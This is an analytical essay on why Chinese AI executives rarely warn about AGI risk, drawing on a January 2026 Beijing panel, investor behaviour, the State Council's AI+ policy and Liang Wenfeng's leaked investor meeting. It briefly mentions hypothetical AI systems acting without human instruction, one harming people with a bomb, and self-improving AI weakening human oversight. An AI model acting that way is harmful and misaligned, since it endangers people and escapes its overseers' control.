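On 10 January 2026, several of the people who build China's AI models met in Beijing at AGI-Next, a summit hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu. The panel included Tang Jie, whose company Zhipu had just gone public; Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models; Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent; and Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Translations of the discussion appear in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star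 Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

Yao explained why some companies pay a premium for the best model. He imagined a well-paid engineer with ten tasks a day. A top model gets nine right and a weaker one gets five, and sorting out the failures takes time and money, so the company buys the top model even if it is much more expensive. Ordinary consumers gain less from extra intelligence, because few of them need a chatbot that understands advanced algebra. When someone asks what to eat tonight, Yao said, knowing the weather and the family's tastes helps more than having a bigger model.

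China has many consumers but fewer companies that pay a premium. Yao said that American customers are more willing to pay and that many Chinese teams go abroad as a result. Yang Qiang also thought that business customers in China were conservative and reluctant to pay, though he expected them to catch up. Lin, who had talked to American companies about how many tokens their customers used for writing code, said that China did not yet have demand on that scale.

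Consumers are also reluctant to pay. When ByteDance began testing a paid version of Doubao in the spring of 2026, a complaint that Doubao was stupid and still charged money became one of the most searched topics on Chinese social media. Huxiu (虎嗅) calculates that comparable American subscriptions cost three to five times as much as Chinese ones.

Chinese companies also face price competition abroad. On 8 September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4-Pro's output at $3.96 per million tokens at busy times, close to the 27 yuan it charged at home. Some American firms have switched to Chinese suppliers because they are cheaper, so a large premium would drive them away.

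Lin said that serving customers also uses up computing power. He estimated that American companies have ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and said that they put a great deal of it into research on the next generation of models. He said that at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". Tang agreed that researchers needed relief from delivery work, and thought that the government might help.

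### How a price war could crowd out talk of danger

Competition might leave executives with little attention for AGI risk. Lin's remark about delivery is some evidence for this, but it is about computing power, and giving a warning takes no chips and very little time. Robin Li has found time for speeches in Shenzhen, Paris and Dubai. A better argument is that a company that uses its chips to serve customers runs fewer experiments with the next generation of models, so it sees fewer of the strange behaviours that alarm American researchers and has less to warn about. In that case, commerce is a cause of the technical lag, and the lag may be the more direct reason executives say little.

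Marketing is a simpler explanation. A company offering a free or very cheap assistant wants people to trust it with their shopping and their children's homework. Telling them that a later version might escape human control would not help it win users, and customers who already think the product is stupid probably wouldn't take the warning seriously.

The builders' own conversation does not fit the argument neatly, because Lin brought up danger without being asked about it. When the moderator asked him what the next big technical advance would be, he said that models might start acting without waiting for a human instruction, and that this creates a bigger risk than a model saying the wrong thing. He gave the example of an AI throwing a bomb into the conference venue, and compared building such systems to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. Lin worked for one of the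 companies that started the price war, and at around the same time he complained about how much work customers created, but neither this pressure nor the subject's sensitivity stopped him from talking about the risk.

Lin mentioned the risk in only a few sentences, then said that AI able to act on its own was a critical next step. He was an engineer speaking mostly to other engineers, and he did not set prices or report to shareholders. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, also spoke that day and used the idea of danger to argue for continuing, saying that people could not let fear halt progress. The contrast is consistent with the commercial explanation, in which the people closest to investors have the most reason to sound confident. But this was only one afternoon's conversation, and Lin and Yang may simply disagree.

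### What investors ask for

Lin's best-known remark that day came when the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. He said 20 percent and called that optimistic, partly because rich Americans tolerate failure. They kept investing in electric cars even though early models had leaking roofs and were involved in fatal accidents, he said, whereas wealthy people in China would prefer something safe. Yao, by contrast, cited electric cars as proof that Chinese companies can take an idea that works and do it better.

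The two views are compatible, because Chinese investors may be slow to back an unproven idea and very quick to back a proven one. If so, AGI, which nobody has built, is hard to sell to them. A founder who added that it might be catastrophic would be asking cautious people to fund something that may not work and may be terrible if it does. Lin's comparison therefore gives executives a reason to stay silent about danger that is unrelated to prices. He also said that attitudes to risk were changing, especially among people born after 2000.

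Investment contracts can also make the founders of Chinese start-ups cautious. Venture investors in China commonly ask for a redemption clause, which obliges the company, and sometimes the founder personally, to buy back their shares if the company does not list on a stock exchange by an agreed date. A founder who could owe a large sum if a listing fails has good reason to avoid saying anything that might put off buyers of the shares. These clauses normally lapse once a company lists, so they could help explain what founders said while they were still raising money, but not what the heads of listed companies say now.

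Investors in Chinese AI companies care about sales growth. Labs and investors told AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* that they think of revenue as price times quantity, and both had been rising. AI's dangers affect that calculation only if they stop customers from buying. But executives can easily discuss AGI in front of shareholders. In June 2026 Xia Lixue, who runs the computing company Infinigence AI, talked about a race towards AGI at a summit organised by the Hong Kong stock exchange (Shen (2026), *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*). Martin Chorzempa has also observed that some Chinese companies discuss recursive self-improvement on earnings calls, which suggests the same.

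Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, tested investors more directly in July, when their founders put AGI first. Yan Junjie promised to take no salary from MiniMax until it achieved AGI. A few days later, on 11 July, Tang wrote to Zhipu's staff that the company "would not pursue short-term monetisation from AI applications" and would spend the next two years on frontier research.

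A Chinese company can publicly put AGI ahead of profit without an immediate sell-off. On Monday 13 July, AI shares fell across Hong Kong and mainland China, but Zhipu's closed almost unchanged at HK$1,645. If investors wanted only quick revenue, Zhipu's shares should have fallen too. Jiang (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, presents this as a success for Tang's plan, but MiniMax had made much the same promise and its shares fell 17 percent, to their lowest price since the listing. Other differences may have mattered, since investors had been enthusiastic about Zhipu's latest model, while MiniMax was trying to raise about $2 billion after its shares had already lost most of their value. One day's trading cannot show that investors rewarded Tang's letter.

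Zhipu's share price over the longer run is better evidence. The shares had risen twelvefold since January, and even after falling from their peak in June they valued the company at HK$730 billion, roughly 900 times its 2025 revenue. Investors would not pay that much for current token sales alone. Executives and investors at the June summit warned that Chinese AI companies looked overvalued, and they may be right, but even an inflated price reflects what investors expect of a company's future.

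Investors were willing to pay a great deal for AGI in 2026, which is a serious problem for the claim that they keep it off the agenda. The claim can hold only in a narrower form, that investors reward talk of AGI as a commercial opportunity but not talk of its dangers. This version fits Eddie Wu's remark about the market for AGI.

### American labs face the same pressure

American companies also lose money, compete for customers and cut prices. In August 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by about 80 percent, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its Fable 5. 吕 attributes the American cuts to competition from DeepSeek and Moonshot. A month later American executives were calling for slower development. Commercial pressure alone therefore cannot explain why Chinese executives say little about AGI risk, but the two markets may reward different kinds of talk.

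American labs sell mainly to the customers Yao described, businesses that pay a premium for the strongest model. In May 2026 the long-context version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost more than 40 times as much as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A company that charges so much for a strong model loses little by warning that its next one may be dangerous, because the warning implies that the model is powerful. The warning may even help sell it. Chinese companies have competed on price, and a warning doesn't help them do that.

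That explains why the American market tolerates warnings, but it is a weaker explanation of where the warnings came from. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as a reason for starting their companies, before they had any customers. They recruited people who already took the danger seriously, and those people now expect their leaders to talk about it. The founders of Alibaba and Baidu set out to build an online marketplace and a search engine. France's Mistral was not founded over safety concerns either, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised its leaders for playing down the risks. Perhaps American executives are unusual in warning about their own products, and Chinese executives are behaving as most business people do.

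If the market matters as well, Chinese companies that sell on performance should start talking about danger before those that sell on price. Moonshot and Zhipu now charge the most, so they should be among the first. Zhipu has gone part of the way. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it advertised the model's skill at finding security flaws, and said it had worked with more than ten security teams to find 2,436 of them in 269 software projects. Some could have crashed Android, Windows and macOS on a large scale. Zhipu advertised this dangerous ability because customers will pay for protection against it, whereas nobody yet sells protection against losing control of AI.

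## The state's AI+ initiative and the priority it gives to use

Chinese AI companies also have to please officials, who buy their products, subsidise their data centres and decide which chatbots they may offer to the public. On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should "prioritize practical application" of AI, which made clear what those officials should encourage (Xinhua, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI*, 2025). It was the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* that these sessions can signal which issues the senior leadership considers important.

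Business Recorder reported that Xi promised support through government procurement, research and the training of skilled people. He also called for AI laws and risk monitoring. Self-reliance was a priority alongside application, since it comes first in the headline of Xinhua's official report, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

### The AI+ document

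Four months later, on 26 August, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a programme for the whole economy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It covers six fields. The name AI+ means adding AI to other sectors, such as manufacturing and health care.

| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for scientific research; AI in biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G |
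| Industry | AI in the design, production and running of factories; smart farm machinery and drones |
| Consumption | AI phones, cars and home devices; digital assistants and companions |
| People's livelihoods | AI tutors, health assistants and help with care of the elderly |
| Governance | Automated paperwork in government offices; disaster warning and public security |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology; help for poorer countries; a leading role for the United Nations |

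The State Council also set targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents, which should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China should have become a smart economy and society. The document does not define whose use counts towards the percentages. Because AI phones and connected cars count alongside agents, the country could make much progress towards the targets as people replace their old phones. No target measures how capable the models are.

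The State Council wants better models, and asks for basic research and work on several technical approaches at once. But many of the rewards it offers are for using AI. It promises government procurement, long-term state investment, national bases where companies can try out applications, and tolerance for trials that fail. It also encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work.

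The State Council's AI+ document lists black-box models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and biased algorithms as dangers. An engineer can treat each of these as a product fault. The State Council also asks for systems to detect risks early and respond to emergencies, but the document does not use the phrase for loss of control, which officials have used elsewhere.

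### How ministries and cities carry it out

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, coordinates the programme, and each ministry and region works out its own version. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and seven other agencies wrote the one for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). They plan to select 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. One of the eight agencies is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also regulates what chatbots may write.

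Some cities have set faster timelines than the national one. Chongqing's action plan of December 2025 brought the 70 percent target forward to 2026 and aimed for 80 percent in 2027. In July 2026, the city's plan for the years to 2030 added a target of more than 250 billion yuan for its core AI industry.

Local governments had experimented with AI+ for almost a decade before it became central policy, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*. *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how provinces and cities offered subsidies after 2017 as they competed to become AI hubs. Governments also set up an average of 238 new venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and these funds reached inland areas where private investors rarely went. An inland city with a target to meet and a fund to spend can offer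 a lot to a company with working products. Experts cited by the Jamestown Foundation think the results so far are superficial, which suggests that a company can earn credit for an AI+ project without changing much.

### Where AGI appears in official plans

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2026, Gong Ke, who runs an institute for AI development strategy at Nankai University, said that the State Council's document contains nothing about AGI or chips, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026) summarises the same session.

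Gong is right about AGI, as the phrase 通用人工智能 does not appear in the Chinese text. He is wrong about chips, because the State Council asks for breakthroughs in AI chips and in the software that makes them usable. He said that the government understands the importance of AGI but has chosen to emphasise the spread of AI.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030, came out in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. This time the planners used 通用人工智能 (AGI), in a clause about exploring pathways towards it. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

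Specialists writing for DigiChina disagree about whether the phrase means AGI here. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thinks it does, while Johanna Costigan reads it as "general-purpose" AI. The surrounding text favours Costigan's reading, because in the next sentence the planners use the same adjective, 通用, for general-purpose large models, which they contrast with models made for one industry. Costigan also points out that the government's annual work report, from the same month, does not mention AGI. In her view, officials think AGI is worth researching but not urgent.

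Costigan thinks this clause is as close as the plan comes to AGI, but the plan also calls for a brain-inspired general intelligence system, listed under brain science among its frontier research projects. This appears beside work on how the brain thinks, so the planners almost certainly did not mean a general-purpose chatbot. They seem to have a small, long-term interest in something like AGI and a much larger programme for putting AI to work. The plan's chapter on AI+ repeats the State Council's six fields and sets the goal of seizing the commanding heights of AI application in industry.

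### An enabler of many industries

Matt Sheehan explains this emphasis by saying that Xi sees AI as something that makes a huge number of other industries more productive, while the American debate centers on AGI. He also told Thompson that AI is by a wide margin the technology China's leaders care about most. The two countries therefore differ less over how important AI is than over what it is for. Sheehan says American safety researchers may be right, but that they have long been drawn to their conclusion, while China's leaders have not.

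Leaders' view of AI's purpose affects which dangers they discuss. If they see AI as a tool for factories, hospitals and schools, the dangers are accidents, wrong diagnoses and pupils who stop thinking for themselves. Some ministry is responsible for each of these, but loss of control is not specific to any one industry.

China's approach to regulation may have a similar effect. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes in DigiChina what the Five-Year Plan calls "trigger-based regulation", in which the state lets a technology develop and intervenes quickly once a concrete problem appears. Regulators who work this way have little reason to ask companies about a catastrophe that hasn't begun. The approach suits fraud or deepfakes, where the first cases do limited harm, but is poorly suited to loss of control, because the first serious case might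 be irreversible.

### How the policy shapes speech without a ban

None of these documents forbids executives to talk about AGI or its dangers, and Costigan notes that Liang Wenfeng has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. But officials can influence what executives talk about without a ban.

Government contracts and subsidies are the state's most obvious means of influence. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argues in DigiChina that they make agreement with the state's aims "the cheapest market option". The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when officials compare bids, so a Chinese bid of 100 million yuan would count as 80 million and beat a foreign bid of 90 million. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the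 Five-Year Plan was final, because large public contracts in effect require it. Sun's examples are about chips rather than what executives say, but a company that will rework its models to win public contracts is unlikely to object to talking about productivity.

Companies also need regulators' approval. Singer and Sheehan describe how regulators first required companies to register recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see on a shopping site or video app, and later adapted the system for chatbots. This gives founders a reason to present their companies as useful and reliable, even if nobody has mentioned AGI. The Five-Year Plan also promises companies a larger part in decisions about national technology projects, so founders who hope to be consulted have a reason to sound interested in the state's goals.

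The policy also gives executives language they can use to discuss AI. The day after the State Council published its document, China Daily's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) paraphrased experts and company executives who welcomed AI as a tool for "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth led by advanced technology, which the State Council had also used. An executive can repeat the term without risk or effort. However, the article is weak evidence of what executives would choose to say, because a state newspaper decides whom to quote and how.

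The Davos session is better evidence, because the executives were speaking for themselves. The moderator, from the state broadcaster CGTN, asked Yutong Zhang, the president of Moonshot, about China's decision to focus on diffusion and not mention AGI. Zhang talked about the size of the Chinese market, the public's openness to new technology and the thousands of robotaxis already on the road. Later Zhang said that Moonshot had built a model comparable to the leading labs' models with 1 percent of their resources. Zhang did not mention AGI in either answer, although it is Moonshot's stated goal.

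Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, did bring up AGI, saying that people tend to imagine one big system when in reality many different models serve different purposes. This is close to Robin Li's view. An economist in the audience asked about negative effects on education and jobs. The session was about AI+, and the two executives answered the questions they were asked, without anyone having to forbid other topics. Moonshot can pursue AGI and still not discuss it when the state's programme sets the topic.

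### The objection that China has not given up on AGI

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, have written articles praising China for spreading AI through its society while the United States concentrates on AGI. CSET agrees that the American focus on large language models is too narrow, but says China has "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. China is investing in more than one route to AGI while also spreading AI through its society.

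One route to AGI is large models like DeepSeek's. Others are AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect brains to computers, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Tan Tieniu, think embodied AI is the most likely to produce an early form of AGI, because the real world supplies limitless data and lets machines learn on their own. CSET adds that Chinese scientists have already taken steps to combine practical AI with AGI research on a city-wide scale.

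Official plans give this some support. The brain-inspired system in the Five-Year Plan matches one of CSET's routes. A draft of Chongqing's AI+ plan for 2026 to 2030 has a section on speeding up the "endogenous evolution" of AI agents. That sounds like agents that improve through their own activity, although a section heading is weak evidence. Thompson reports that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human intervention.

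CSET's evidence is mostly about scientists and state research, and does not show how much money goes to AGI compared with AI+. But it weakens the contrast between applications and AGI that the commercial explanation relies on. If AGI will develop from machines working in factories and streets, then using AI there is one way to pursue AGI, and a company that talks only about applications may still be working towards it. AGI's absence from the State Council's document is also weaker evidence of the state's priorities than it seems, because the document is about spreading AI and the research goals appear elsewhere.

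China is funding several routes to AGI, which makes it less likely that executives avoid the subject because officials dislike it. But the funding makes the lack of warnings harder to explain, because it gives the country and the people who run its AI companies more reason to discuss what might go wrong.

### Steering and censorship

A government can steer speech by rewarding some kinds of talk, or censor it by punishing others. When an executive warns of catastrophe under censorship, the executive or the company loses something, such as a licence, whereas under steering alone the executive only misses a chance to please an official. Steering doesn't depend on fear. For example, a founder who has spent a year preparing bids for AI+ projects may have stopped thinking about losing control of AI.

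The state pays companies to put applications first, so the business culture is partly a product of policy. This complicates the argument that business culture explains executives' silence better than censorship does, because business culture and political influence are not separate causes. Evidence that executives talk about products because products make money would not show that politics had little to do with it.

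State steering also makes it harder to test whether business culture or censorship explains why executives say little about AGI risk. If steering has changed what executives pay attention to, they should be as quiet about danger in private as in public, as the business-culture explanation also predicts. If officials then begin to reward talk about danger, executives should start talking, as the censorship explanation also predicts. A researcher who considered only those two explanations could mistake steering for either of them.

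Influence between the state and companies runs in both directions. Li's appeal to the government to promote applications came almost two years before the AI+ document, and the State Council later used much the same term as his, "AI-native", for the products and companies it wants. Singer and Sheehan describe another case from April 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration drafted very strict rules for generative AI, including a requirement that everything a chatbot produced be true and accurate. Scholars objected in public, Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were milder. The price war also began more than a year before the State Council's document, so in 2025 the state was putting money and targets behind a preference for applications that some of the largest companies already had.

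Steering can also turn into something close to censorship. Losing a contract is a punishment, rather than a missed reward, if the company could normally have expected to win it. For a company that sells mainly to the public sector, falling out of favour might hurt as much as a fine, and Sun warns that "the cost of misreading direction is high". An executive who stays quiet for that reason is self-censoring, even if the policy itself offers only rewards. The State Council ends its document by telling officials to strengthen "propaganda and guidance" and build a broad social consensus. An official could do this by praising successful projects, which is steering, or by deleting complaints, which is censorship.

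Comparing companies that depend on the state to different degrees can help show how strongly it steers them. Zhipu competes for public contracts, while MiniMax sells largely to consumers abroad. If the steering were powerful, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, should keep closer to the official line. Yet his letter to staff in July 2026 put research ahead of applications, nearly the opposite of what AI+ encourages, and MiniMax put AGI first in the same month. Two companies are a small sample, but official enthusiasm for applications evidently does not prevent a founder from putting AGI first. It could have more effect on talk about danger, which customers and investors don't reward either.

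Chorzempa finds that the Five-Year Plan, like the American government's AI Action Plan, treats AI as a strategic contest and aims to speed up its development. The Trump administration has also sided with "accelerationists" against more cautious people, whom critics call "doomers". American executives have warned of catastrophe anyway, so a government's preference for speed does not by itself keep executives quiet. Chorzempa thinks the two plans differ most in the role of the state, which is much more active in China. If state steering has more effect there, it is probably because Chinese companies depend more on the government for customers, money and permission.

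## Firms that name AGI as their goal, and what they say about its dangers

According to the commercial explanation, Chinese companies seldom discuss AGI's dangers because they are working towards something else. Several companies do name AGI as their goal, which makes the explanation testable. If it is right, the heads of Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek should mention the dangers more often than Robin Li does. If they mention them just as rarely, the choice of goal can't explain why.

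### Alibaba and superintelligence

Alibaba earns its money from online shopping and cloud computing, as an application-first company would, yet it talks about artificial superintelligence (ASI). *China lags behind US at AI frontier but could quickly catch up* describes Alibaba's Eddie Wu as normally shy of the media, but he raised the subject at a developer conference in Hangzhou in September 2025. He said that AGI would "not only amplify human intelligence but also unlock human potential" and open the way to ASI, which could then produce a generation of "super scientists" and "full-stack super engineers" to work on unsolved problems.

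Wu described three stages of AI development, in which AI first learns from people, then acts on its own to assist them, and finally improves itself recursively and surpasses them. He asked how people should live alongside an AI more intelligent than they are, and answered that he was optimistic and that people and AI would find a new way of working together. He compared ASI to electricity, saying it would multiply intellect as electricity had multiplied physical strength.

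Wu came to the same question that Altman and Amodei answer with warnings, so his case can't be explained by the subject never coming up. His remarks do fit the idea that executives talk about what their audience rewards. He was addressing developers who might rent Alibaba's computing power, and he predicted that only a handful of giant cloud platforms would survive worldwide. People who believe in ASI are potential customers for such a platform, but customers who fear it may hesitate.

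### Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu

The specialist developers have even less reason to avoid the subject, since they sell stronger models. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Moonshot describes its goal as AGI and globalization. Yang Zhilin has said that fear must not halt progress, and Yan Junjie has promised to forgo a salary until MiniMax reaches AGI. Both founders speak of AGI as something to welcome. That doesn't prove that either thinks it is safe, because American founders who warn of catastrophe also stand to grow rich from AGI.

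During 2026 Chinese developers also began to talk openly about AI that improves itself. In March Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, told policymakers and investors at a state-backed forum in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that she saw a practical path to it. A few months later Anthropic, which thought it was getting closer to recursive self-improvement, asked for "the option" of a temporary worldwide pause in AI development because of the risk of losing control.

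Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Both remarks appear in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), an article by the AI safety researcher Jacques Thibodeau. An executive who calls the idea plain has no need to play it down or apologise for it. Luo raised self-improving AI in a state-backed setting with policymakers present, so the topic was evidently permissible by the spring of 2026.

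Tang Jie is the clearest exception to the silence about danger. In autumn 2026 he described recursive self-improvement as a critical pathway to AGI and argued that AI that improves itself could transform research while creating new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). Unlike Wu and Yang, Tang put the goal and the danger in the same argument. He did so as co-founder of Zhipu, a listed company that bids for public contracts and whose shares had held up when he put research ahead of revenue. Many American researchers think a catastrophe would start with weaker human oversight, though the two are not the same. Tang is also a Tsinghua University scientist with a long-standing interest in keeping superintelligent systems to human purposes, so his remarks may owe more to his background than to Zhipu's goal.

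### Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors

The best evidence of what executives say when they expect no publicity comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who rarely speaks in public. On 20 May 2026, while DeepSeek was raising money from outsiders for the first time, he held an online meeting with investors that lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes. He talked for about two and a half hours and then answered questions. On the night of 22 July, a transcript of about 34,000 characters began to spread on the Chinese internet.

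The transcript is probably genuine. 李 and 温 (2026), two National Business Daily reporters, obtained a copy for *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, and an unnamed institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the meeting and the content to them. On 22 May, two months before the leak, TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang was telling investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercial products, which is also the main theme of the transcript. DeepSeek did not confirm the document, according to Feng (2026) in *Low profile, high AI ambition*.

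The transcript's wording is less reliable than its substance. It reads like raw speech-recognition output, with broken sentences and obvious mishearings. An investor asks, for example, about catching up with "Office" and "MIS". The consultancy Momentum Works, which translated part of the discussion into English, takes the puzzling name to mean DeepSeek's own training software, but the speakers were more likely comparing DeepSeek with Anthropic's models Opus and Mythos. Such mistakes make it unwise to rest an argument on a single word, but they could hardly remove a whole subject from the transcript of a meeting of nearly four hours.

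### AGI as the only main line

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the "main line" of AGI. He ruled out video generation, which he considered a good business, because it would not raise the upper limit of machine intelligence. The chatbot and selling model access to companies were by-products of the research. He said DeepSeek had no sales staff or customer service, and at one point had not wanted to keep maintaining the chatbot, but the users would not leave. He compared the fight for consumers in 2025 to picking up sesame seeds when there was a watermelon further on.

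He thought DeepSeek was far from fully commercializing. He said that anyone who had brought him plans for product lines in the past three years would have been wasting time, because nobody could foresee what the technology would do. In his view, if progress stopped, selling access to the existing models would be enough to support a listed company. Robin Li has argued nearly the opposite.

Liang described progress towards AGI as a staircase on which each step depends on the one below. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) gives the same sequence in its selected quotations.

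| Step | When | What Liang expected it to add |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2025 | The model reasons in stages before answering, and beats the best people at contest mathematics and programming |
| Agents | 2026 | The model carries out a wider range of tasks |
| Continual learning | Next, though nobody has a method that works | The model learns a job as a new employee does over two months |
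| "Singularity" | After continual learning | The model can do everything people can do, and develops its own successor |
| Embodied AI | Last | Robots do housework and look after the elderly |

Liang explained that he used the word "singularity" out of habit, because early prophets had expected a sudden leap. He himself expected a long, gradual change. When an investor asked whether this meant there was no critical point, he replied, "It has no critical point, but it is non-linear." AI can speed up research on AI, so progress may accelerate.

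DeepSeek's staff were already using its models to help build new ones. Liang said that this was the first purpose of each new model and the fastest route to AGI, though the models still worked alongside people. When an investor asked what he would want from AGI before robots were ready, he said he hoped it could develop the next version of the model for him. Liang's idea of AGI is therefore very close to recursive self-improvement.

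### What nobody mentioned

Neither Liang nor any of the investors raised the possibility that AGI could be dangerous. The Chinese words for safety (安全) and loss of control (失控) do not occur in the circulating transcript, and nobody discusses catastrophe, misuse or regulation. Liang uses the word for risk (风险) when talking about money and staff. He says the company's greatest risk is losing key employees, and that if they stay, DeepSeek is almost certain to achieve AGI. He comes closest to a safety problem when discussing hallucination, which he treats as a product fault that can wait. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also concludes that the dangers of AGI "never come up".

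The investors' questions gave Liang several easy chances to raise concerns about keeping AI under control. One investor asked whether a model that trains itself could go beyond everything people know. Liang thought it could, and gave the example of AlphaGo, which played a move in the board game Go that no human had seen before. Another asked what human taste and intuition would be worth once AI could evolve by itself, and he replied that AI already had both.

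Liang did talk about what AI should do for humanity. He said that DeepSeek had started from a great goodwill towards the world, and that employees cheered in the company's group chat when he cut one model's price to a quarter of what it had been. He called the company's approach "restraint" (克制), meaning that it took a modest profit and gave its models away. He argued that a company hoping to capture 5 percent of the world's economic output would lose to one content with 1 percent, which would in turn lose to one content with 0.1 percent. The danger he saw was that a single company would try to keep AI's gains to itself, and he trusted competition to prevent that.

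DeepSeek is therefore a counterexample to the idea that firms don't discuss AGI's dangers because AGI isn't their goal. It puts AGI first and treats products as a sideline, and its founder, Liang, thinks about the good of humanity, yet the dangers did not come up. His stated beliefs offer another reason. He expects the change to be gradual and thinks people need to share AGI fairly, so he may feel no urge to warn anyone.

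### How much an investor meeting can reveal

Liang spoke freely about other awkward subjects. He said that DeepSeek could buy some "non-compliant" chips, and that nearly all the machines arriving in the next few months would be from Nvidia. He said it would take four of Huawei's newest chips to replace one of Nvidia's, and that Huawei's came out two years later. He also said that the government would not give him a cent. These are risky things to say when self-reliance is national policy and Washington restricts chip sales. The host asked everyone not to record the meeting or pass on the figures. If Liang was willing to say these things, fear of officials is unlikely to be why he didn't mention loss of control.

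However, a state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, put 1 billion yuan into the round, according to a Chinese account translated by Sinocism (2026). At the reported valuation, this bought about a quarter of one percent of the company. Someone from the fund may have been listening in May, which would make the meeting less private than it looked. But such a listener would have found Liang's remarks about chips at least as unwelcome as a remark about the dangers of AGI.

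Liang also does not seem to have been trying hard to please investors. He supplied 20 billion of the more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) raised in the round, while Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. As the largest backer, he could tell the others that revenue was not his goal, and he did. This weakens the argument, at least in his case, that executives leave out danger because investors would punish them for mentioning it.

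Still, an investor meeting reveals little about a founder's private fears. The audience was deciding whether to buy shares, so they asked about chips, costs, staff and timing. Even a founder who was very worried about loss of control might have left it out because it did not affect the share price. The transcript also can't show what Liang tells his researchers or officials. It does show that he explained AGI to people he needed to convince without raising the subject, and that nobody in the audience asked about it. Amodei's investors, by contrast, can hardly avoid his warnings, since he publishes them.

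Liang said as little about AGI's dangers in a closed meeting as he did in public, which counts against the simplest form of the censorship explanation. He also rejected an application-first culture in that meeting, so his reticence there doesn't support that explanation.

### What the leak cost DeepSeek

Liang's remarks spread quickly, and the Chinese press highlighted his comments on Nvidia chips and China's lag behind the United States. Within days, DeepSeek told some prospective investors that they would not be signing agreements for its second funding round as they had expected, Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. DeepSeek had been seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion. People familiar with the matter told Fan and Li that the pause stemmed partly from Liang's frustration over the online reports,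 and that the company might resume the deal later. ChinaTalk wrote that Liang was reportedly furious and that he had pushed back plans to list the company on a stock exchange.

None of this concerned AGI's dangers, but it affects how much anyone will learn about them. Liang expected his remarks at a closed meeting to stay private, but two months later they were all over the internet. Other founders will probably be more careful about what they tell investors, so later leaks may be less informative. The episode also shows that executives can have reasons for keeping quiet that involve neither culture nor politics, such as protecting a deal.

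### What DeepSeek's researchers say

Some of Liang's employees have been more open than he has. In November 2025, six Hangzhou start-ups appeared together at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Five sent their founders, but Liang sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reports that Chen restated DeepSeek's fundamental goal, AGI, and voiced concern about AI's effects. He worried mainly that machines would take over most human work within a couple of decades, and he wanted technology companies to help protect the public. This is a serious warning, but it is about unemployment rather than catastrophe.

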